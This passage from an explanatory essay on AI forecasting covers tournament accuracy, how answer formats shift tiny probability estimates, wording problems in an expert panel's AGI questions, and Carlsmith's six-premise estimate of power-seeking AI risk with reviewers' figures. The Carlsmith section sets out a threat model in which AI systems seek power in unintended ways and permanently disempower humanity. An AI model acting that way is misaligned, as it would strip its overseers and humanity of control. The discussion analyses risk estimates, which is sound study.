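| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.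 Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change, although the AI and climate specialists were different people.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

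Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where these algorithms are hard to beat. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. On AI, most people erred in the same direction, so taking the median couldn't correct the error.

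### Whether four AI questions are enough

Four questions are a small sample, and a good forecaster can be unlucky. How strong this evidence is depends on how independent the four results were. If they were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities gives the chance it assigned to all four happening, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. The results would then favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

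But the results were not independent. The same advances in language models lay behind all four, so someone who underestimated those advances would get all four wrong. If the four count as a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 (24.6 divided by 9.7). The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two ratios. Someone who began undecided between the groups should give the experts' view of AI progress more weight, perhaps a good deal more.

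The objection is stronger against ranking individuals, since one shared surprise is weak evidence of who is skilled. The objection is also right that the results don't settle the risk estimates. Faster progress brings any danger closer, but the probability of extinction also depends on two things the Olympiad result gives no evidence about: whether developers can make AI systems follow human intentions, and whether people deploy systems that don't.

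### A short-run record and a figure for 2100

Superforecasters have proven records, but short-run accuracy in 2022 to 2025 supports neither the 0.38 percent estimate nor the 3 percent one. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their short-run scores and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero.

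The test is weak because many of the 38 questions were easy, so the scores measure skill only roughly and can hide a real relationship. For now, though, the scores can't be used to vouch for anyone's estimates of AI risk. Strong forecasters outside the tournament don't settle the matter either. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a forecasting group, had done very well in other contests and gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster.

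Forecasting skill may also decline over longer time horizons. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of geopolitical forecasts over five years and more, starts from the view that predictability tends to fall with time, but at different rates for different things. It looked at slow-changing variables, which give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. There are no past human extinctions from which to learn how fast predictability falls for that question.

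Even the outcome in 2100 would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. If AI had caused extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If it hadn't, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because they gave that outcome a 99.62 percent chance and the experts gave it 97 percent. Under the squared-gap rule, the experts' penalty would be 0.0009 on a scale that runs to 1, so forecasters would have almost no incentive to choose carefully between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

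It would take many comparable events to tell whether forecasters who say 3 percent are more accurate than those who say 0.38 percent. If both groups gave those probabilities for each of a hundred independent events and none happened, the evidence would favor the lower figure by about 14 to 1. Weather forecasters get that many cases in a few months. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. They will test forecasts made eight years ahead rather than two or three.

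### One question in two answer formats

The institute also put the extinction questions to the public, in a survey of 912 college graduates described in the tournament's full report (2023). Their median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different answer format. Respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

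The first median fell from 5 percent, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI extinction fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. The same group of people gave both estimates, but a government weighing the cost of a safety measure against the deaths it might prevent could reach opposite decisions depending on which one it used.

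The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger suggests that these people may have no sense of how rare one-in-a-million events are, or that they may be using the lowest available number to say they think the risk is very small. In the second case, their answers are sincere, but the numbers come mostly from the list.

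The median also exaggerates the change in a divided group. Suppose 49 of 100 people give 5 percent in both formats, while the other 51 switch from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. The median falls by a factor of 750,000, but the mean falls by about half, to about 2.5 percent. The institute's published comparison uses medians, so it doesn't show how many people kept a high estimate.

### Why small probabilities move so easily

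Someone who answers in whole percentages and thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible can't go below 1 percent without saying 0. The scale from 1 to 99 percent covers only two factors of ten, so every probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion ends up at the bottom of it. In the 1-in-X format, each extra zero makes the answer ten times smaller, and respondents have only the examples to guide them on where to stop.

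Few people have experience that could guide them in estimating very small probabilities. On an ordinary day they meet plenty of events with a 10 or 50 percent chance, but almost none that they would recognise as having a 1 in 100,000 chance. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris 2023, written with the institute) adds that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction asks people to think about such a probability.

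The format of a probability also affects how risky it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5 percent" as less risky than "1 in 20". To convey the same level of risk, a respondent would then have to give a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format than as a percentage. This fits the direction of the public's shift, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a 750,000-fold drop.

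A percentage given in conversation may express little more than the speaker's mood. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist and put the chance of AI causing extinction at about 15 percent. That is about 40 times the superforecasters' median.

By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters and experts, so it is unknown whether they are as sensitive to format. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament gives this some support. Both groups put the chance of extinction from non-human causes at 0.004 percent, so the percentage format did not stop them from using very small numbers when they had a reason to.

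Even an effect much smaller than the one seen in the public would matter. The experts' figure for extinction caused by AI is eight times the superforecasters'. If the 1-in-X format lowered only the experts' median by a factor of ten, their answer would be 0.3 percent and the current disagreement would disappear. If both groups moved by the same factor, the disagreement would remain, but both headline numbers would be ten times too high or too low, depending on which format is right.

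### Attempts at a remedy

The institute's main approach is to test question formats on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this on the host, Luisa Rodriguez, in her interview with him and Harris. She first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The real figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was at least 20 times too low and her second was nearly correct. The lightning example raised her estimate, whereas the examples in the public survey lowered people's estimates.

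Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a larger experiment of this kind. Among the first few hundred people's forecasts, some formats produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up. Morris lists other tests, such as checking whether a forecaster's tiny probabilities contradict one another and asking about simulated worlds where the organisers know the truth. A reader of that post suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure within that range.

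Some of these methods conflict. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1 percent, but it also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which people have to do when they use a list of reference events. It suggests giving the same number in several formats. For a forecast, this would mean asking respondents for both a percentage and a frequency, and showing them any contradiction before they settle on a figure.

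Researchers can compare people's estimates of the risk of dying from a bee sting with recorded deaths, and so identify which format for eliciting probabilities gives the most accurate estimates. They can't do this for AI extinction, so they would have to assume that the same format works best there, which may not be true.

The tournament's medians are already in use. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* removes the biological share from the experts' 6 percent and uses 5.1 percent in its calculations. Karger, who discussed that work in the interview, suggests that anyone building a model on the tournament's figures should add more uncertainty to them, because nobody knows how much they reflect people's beliefs and how much they reflect the way the institute asked its questions.

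## Forecasts of a stand-in event or a panel's vote

AGI is harder to identify than human extinction, because people may still argue about whether it exists long after a company says it has built it. Organisers who want to score forecasts about AGI therefore need a resolution criterion they can check, such as a test result, an official statistic, one person's statement or a vote. What they check is called a stand-in event. Strictly, the forecast is about the stand-in, which can happen earlier or later than the arrival of AGI.

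Forecasts about jobs can also rely on a stand-in. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked a panel of 339 experts how the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would change by the end of 2030, and the median answer was growth of 2 percent. The outcome is measured by employment in just six occupations: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. Developers make up 37 percent of the workers in this group, so if AI removed a fifth of their jobs and no others, the measure would fall by 7 percent, far more than office employment as a whole.

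Other forecasts depend on someone's judgment. The same panel forecast whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The outcome is decided by a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. If people found the solution with AI's help, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The official answer can therefore remain "no" for some time after a proof exists.

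### Metaculus's AGI question

Metaculus has collected nearly 2,000 forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its question resolves when a single AI system meets four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human.
- It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
- It solves interview-level programming problems from a test set called APPS.
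- It has general robotic skills.

In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The median had been about 50 years away in 2020. It was 2040 by the end of October 2022 and about 2031 by early 2025. Both the 25 percent and 50 percent dates then shifted later by two years.

The robotics condition could make the question resolve too late. Robots lag behind software, so AI might do most remote jobs and speed up scientific research while the question stays open. The question could also resolve too early, because no condition requires a system to work independently for long periods or to produce new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Readers also can't tell from the date alone whether the recent two-year delay reflects pessimism about robots, pessimism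 about AI in general or a change in who was forecasting.

80,000 Hours compares this forecast with one from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but it wrongly describes the two definitions as the same. The tournament's question, which appears in full in a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, has no robotics condition. It instead requires the system to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, superforecasters expected their event 20 years later than Metaculus users expected theirs, although the superforecasters' event was probably easier to achieve. The definitions therefore can't explain the gap, which must come mostly from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

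### Whether Nick Bostrom says AGI exists

The tournament also asked whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. This criterion is easy to apply because it depends only on his opinion, but forecasters have to predict his standards as well as the technology. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the three years were 1, 20.5 and 74.8 percent, and the experts' were 3, 45.5 and 85 percent.

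Soon after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants directly about AGI. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. It also asked about a measurable stand-in, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent. Hadshar reports these medians, using the Bostrom forecasts of people who also took the later survey:

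| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 45.5% |
| AGI exists by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output jumps by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

If Bostrom would affirm AGI only once AI could replace human labour, the probability in the first row could not exceed that in the second, because the second allows 20 more years. A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 would give a little over a 40 percent chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070, about three times their direct estimate for AGI.

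One explanation is that participants expect Bostrom to accept a less capable system as AGI. Another is that different people answered. About 30 superforecasters and 13 experts forecast Bostrom's view, while 78 superforecasters and 59 experts answered the direct question in a later survey, which had no team discussion or rewards for accuracy. ChatGPT came out during that survey, but its release would more likely have raised the direct estimates than lowered them. Whatever the cause, the tournament's 75 percent figure for AGI by 2100 is a prediction about Bostrom's view, and participants' own estimates were much lower.

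### How a vote became a 23 percent chance

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the white-collar forecast, is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues counted an ability as achieved if some AI system could do the task about as reliably as a human professional and for no more than that person's pay. The descriptions covered many abilities, including these:

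| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Good enough for a mainstream publisher, with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
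| Research | AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Fast advances that improve on existing technology | Years of work take days, weeks or months |

The institute asked experts to predict what percent of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It plans to settle the question by asking the panel in December 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and 28 percent "slow", which leaves 49 percent for "moderate". The middle half of the experts gave between 10 and 30 percent for "rapid".

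When the report came out in November 2025, its main text said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and in December titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, published an analysis of it. The report had mixed up three quantities:

- Belief, the chance that progress will be rapid. The main text described the result this way.
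- Verdict, the chance that the panel will say progress was rapid. A footnote described the question this way.
- Vote share, the percentage of panelists who will say so. The survey asked for this.

To show how belief and verdict come apart, titotal imagined a forecaster who thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. This forecaster expects the panel to say "rapid" 90 percent of the time if progress is rapid and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The panel can then reach a "rapid" verdict in two ways:

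- Progress is rapid and the panel says so: 0.23 × 0.90 = 20.7 percent.
- Progress is not rapid and the panel says it is: 0.77 × 0.20 = 15.4 percent.

The total is 36 percent, well above the forecaster's belief of 23 percent. Even if the panel errs only 10 percent of the time in either direction, the total is 28 percent, because the forecaster thinks rapid progress is unlikely and so expects more false reports of it than misses. According to titotal, the forecast of the panel's verdict matches the forecaster's belief only if the forecaster considers the panel infallible. The two can also match if the errors cancel, as they do here when the panel misses rapid progress 10 percent of the time and wrongly reports it about 3 percent of the time.

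Running the calculation backwards shows how little a verdict forecast of 23 percent reveals about belief:

| Chance the panel says "rapid" if progress is rapid | Chance it says "rapid" if progress is not | Belief that produces a 23 percent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A vote share isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may think that candidate is almost certain to win. In titotal's version, the forecaster expects 49 of the panel's 57 members to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 11 if it isn't. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is about 20 members, or 35 percent of the panel. This question is scored on squared error, so that average is the best answer, even though the forecaster doesn't expect 20 votes in either case. If the score depended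 on the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 11 members, or about 20 percent.

The forecasts of the verdict and the vote share are almost equal in this example, at 36 and 35 percent, but they can differ more. Suppose 60 percent of panelists say "rapid" when progress is rapid and 30 percent say it when it isn't, so the majority is always right. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance should then give a "rapid" verdict a 23 percent chance, but predict a vote share of 37 percent. A forecaster certain that progress won't be rapid should still predict a vote share of 30 percent.

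Few panelists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what it was asking for. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Murphy and colleagues left another LEAP question, about AI in school classrooms, out of their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

### The defence and the correction

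Karger and his colleague Connacher Murphy told titotal, in response to the criticism, that their main reason for the wording was to be able to score the answers. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so asking experts what they believe could never show which of them forecast well. They also argued that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member. Karger gave the example of Bob, a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful prediction of what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him if he is right.

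A single answer can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who predicts a 50 percent chance of a "rapid" verdict may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or may expect the panelists to answer at random. Another argument for the institute's approach, offered by a reader of the analysis, is that people sometimes answer more honestly when asked what others think. That would be a reason to ask both questions, as titotal recommends. Panelists would give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody could score, and then forecast the panel's answers, which the institute could score.

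The institute was already willing to ask questions it couldn't score for accuracy. In the same survey, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the "technological Richter scale", which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by how much they change society. Murphy and colleagues called that question inherently subjective and gave prizes for good explanations instead of accurate forecasts.

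The institute changed the report's wording in three places, and it now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger objected to calling the error important, because each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepts that the rest of the report does not depend on this question, but it was one of only a handful about AI progress in general. It was also easy to quote, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the result as the odds experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline. The new wording describes the question correctly, but the answers are the same, and nobody knows how many panelists gave their own probability for the scenario and how many predicted the panel's vote.

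### Whether "slow" was slow

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's separate complaint about the "slow" scenario, which already assumes a lot of progress. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching all of it by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. Panelists had no lower option, so those who expected less progress had to treat "slow" as the closest match. Calling a demanding scenario "slow" may also have made the faster ones seem more normal.

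Bouchard's evidence is mainly about robots. Metaculus users forecast a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robotics, expected household humanoids around 2035. Bouchard's complaint is much weaker for software. In May 2026, METR found that an AI model completed software tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success. The "slow" scenario requires success on only half of eight-hour jobs, so AI had already reached that part of it or was close.

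The scenarios combine abilities that may arrive years apart. If AI in 2030 writes better software than any person but robots still struggle to load a dishwasher, the panel will have to decide which matters more. Forecasters therefore have to predict the panel's decision as well as the progress of AI.

### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked panelists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked what year they would expect this to happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80 percent,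 with a median year of 2047.

"AGI by 2050" leaves out the forecast's condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by the 80 percent chance that the condition is met gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. The 80 percent is a probability, unlike the 23 percent from 2025, but it is a forecast of the panel's verdict, so it depends on how readily panelists will call a system AGI.

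The post also defines AGI in two ways, once in the main text and once in a footnote:

| | Main text | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Human to beat | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards | The top human performer |
| Work covered | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The vast majority of non-physical work tasks |
| Cost | At most five times the cost of human labour | No limit |

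Each definition is stricter than the other in some ways. An AI that beat 95 percent of professionals at every office task, but not the very best, would meet the main text's definition and fail the footnote's. An AI that beat the best humans at nearly all office tasks but failed in one occupation, or cost ten times as much as a person, would meet the footnote's definition and fail the main text's. The 2050 date could shift by an unknown amount depending on which definition panelists had in mind.

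The same survey repeated the technological Richter scale question. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered it both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

Panelists also forecast a figure that anyone can check within months, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success that METR will have measured by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, 84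 percent of the rise that experts expected by the end of the year had happened, and the figure had passed the public's median forecast. This jump partly reflects when METR publishes results, since the figure changes only when METR adds a model.

Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8. Taken together, the experts' medians imply that the first advance takes eight months and the second takes three years or more. Some experts may expect progress to slow that sharply, but the two medians can also come from different people, and many panelists may not have compared their two answers.

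## Risk estimates made by multiplying probabilities

The surveys and panels described so far mostly asked people for a single estimate of an outcome's probability. A forecaster can instead split the outcome into steps, giving the first step an ordinary probability and each later step a conditional probability, which is its chance if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. An estimate made this way is a conditional chain. For example, if a burglar has a 10 percent chance of choosing a certain house this year, and a 50 percent chance of getting in if he chooses it, the chance that he breaks in is 5 percent.

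A chain of probabilities shows readers where the final number comes from, and someone who finds it too low can say which step they dispute. Splitting the estimate into steps doesn't add data. Police records could supply both burglary figures, but every probability in a chain about AI catastrophe is based on judgment.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known AI risk estimate made by multiplying probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers only the risk that people lose control of AI systems by 2070 and the systems take power from humanity. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on a realistic model of what gaining power would do for them.

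| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
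| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65 percent for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He drew on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion, but did not explain the forecast in the report. He gave premise 3 only 40 percent because he expected tests to expose many dangerous systems, and companies to have reasons not to release doubtful ones. He gave premise 4 a higher probability because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, some companies will be tempted to release dangerous systems anyway. He gave premise 5 only 40 percent because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humanity losing power for good. He admitted that he hadn't thought very much about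 premise 6.

Carlsmith also listed reasons to doubt the whole exercise. He wrote that detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and that he had discussed the subject mostly with people who already worried about it.

### How far small changes move the result

Raising Carlsmith's probability for every premise by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100 percent, gives a product of 12.7 percent, while lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6 percent. The first result is almost eight times the second. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of premise 4 should be 55 or 75 percent.

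A change of a given size affects the product most when it is made to the lowest premises. Raising one of the 40 percent premises to 50 raises the product by a quarter, while raising the 80 percent premise to 90 raises it by an eighth. Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises and got results from about 1 to about 40 percent. He said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

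Multiplication can also produce more digits than the inputs justify. The online post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives its estimate to two decimal places, though one of the probabilities in the post is a round 30 percent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but gave no reasons and no new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the rise, because even certainty about premise 1 would bring the product only to 7.9 percent. He must have raised at least one later premise or given more weight to dangers outside the chain. Raising each premise by only five to ten points is enough to reach 10 percent. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that he now put less weight on his gut feeling, which was more sceptical than his reasoning. That may account for part of the rise.

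### Whether multiplying biases the answer

One objection is that splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower the product, because forecasters seldom give a step 99 percent even when it is that likely. If six steps each have a 99 percent chance, the whole chain has a 94 percent chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 90 percent gets 53 percent.

Carlsmith raised this problem himself and tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent. He notes that this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. His better reply is that a direct guess has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things must happen for the catastrophe to occur. Sempere (2023) makes a similar point in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*. When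 a chain gives a low number, the method may be biased, or the catastrophe may really need several separate things to happen. Sempere is uneasy about people who consider only the first explanation.

A second objection is that people estimating the later steps find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives an example from American politics. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had counted six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. But a candidate who survives two stages has proved stronger than he looked, so his chance at the third should be higher. If Silver had started at 50 percent and used 80 percent for the other five stages,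 he would have got 16 percent.

The same can happen with Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that people are bad at controlling them, and the probability of premise 5 should reflect that. Carlsmith made this kind of adjustment at premise 4, but nobody can check whether he adjusted enough. titotal doesn't conclude that forecasters should stop splitting predictions into steps, because outsiders do have to get through a long campaign, and most fail.

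The third objection is that a catastrophe can happen by a route the chain leaves out. Companies might release a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive, or build one out of curiosity without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this and says the product of the probabilities is a lower bound for the danger he describes, to which he would add perhaps one or two percentage points. He does not count catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to do harm.

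In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate is much too low. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so forecasters should multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. If survival takes six successes with an 80 percent chance each, the chance of survival is 26 percent and the chance of disaster is 74 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome a forecaster splits into steps. But the bias towards low products also applies to a chain for survival, where it makes the danger look too large.

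### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith published reviews by twelve people, most of whom gave their own figure for each premise. The reviewers included the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's models. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the questions to 21 superforecasters. This table gives some of the answers, in percent. The last column is each person's stated overall figure, which isn't always the product of their figures for the premises.

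| Who | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
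| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2 percent, for opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that such systems would exist by 2070, while the engineer expected them but thought people would prevent serious damage. If the systems do arrive, Wallace's other figures imply a risk of 17 percent and the engineer's only 2.5 percent. Without the separate figures for each premise, the two would have seemed to agree. Rohin Shah's estimate in the *Alignment Newsletter* was also close to Carlsmith's. Shah estimated the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 percent, then decided that the figure for premise 4 had been too low and raised the total to about 4 percent.

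The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. For the last three, their medians give a combined probability of 0.5 percent, compared with 25 percent from his estimates. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith says he moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on long-run questions is less proven. He also considers premise 6 largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill is little help.

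The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their median answer for all six together was 1 percent. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he gave an overall estimate of 65 percent. These gaps fit the objection that multiplying a chain of probabilities gives too low a result. They don't prove it, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products, and because the direct answers may be less accurate than the products.

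The twelve reviewers' overall figures have a mean of about 17 percent and a median of about 3 percent. Their geometric mean of odds, which very small answers pull down, is about 1.3 percent. The choice of average affects the combined estimate more than any single premise does.

### Bates's 1.6 percent

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Alex Bates, 2022) based its main claim on this choice. Bates, a health economist, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if AGI is developed. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online AI risk forums, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Bates adapted the questions from Carlsmith's premises, asking respondents to assume that AGI exists, removing the 2070 deadline,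 and adding a step to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose.

Bates first averaged the answers to each of the six steps and multiplied the averages, which gave 18.7 percent. Bates then ran a simulation to account for how widely the answers varied. The computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step separately, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or more.

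The products cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent leaves the product unchanged. Bates summarised the 5,000 products by their geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6 percent. Their ordinary mean was 9.65 percent.

An example with two invented experts shows how much of this comes from the method. In a chain of three steps, the worried expert gives every step a probability of 90 percent and the calm one gives every step 10 percent. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 72.9 percent for the worried expert and 0.1 percent for the calm one. Mixing their answers, as Bates did, gives eight possible chains, six of which match neither expert's views. The table applies the same calculations to the two experts and to Bates's respondents.

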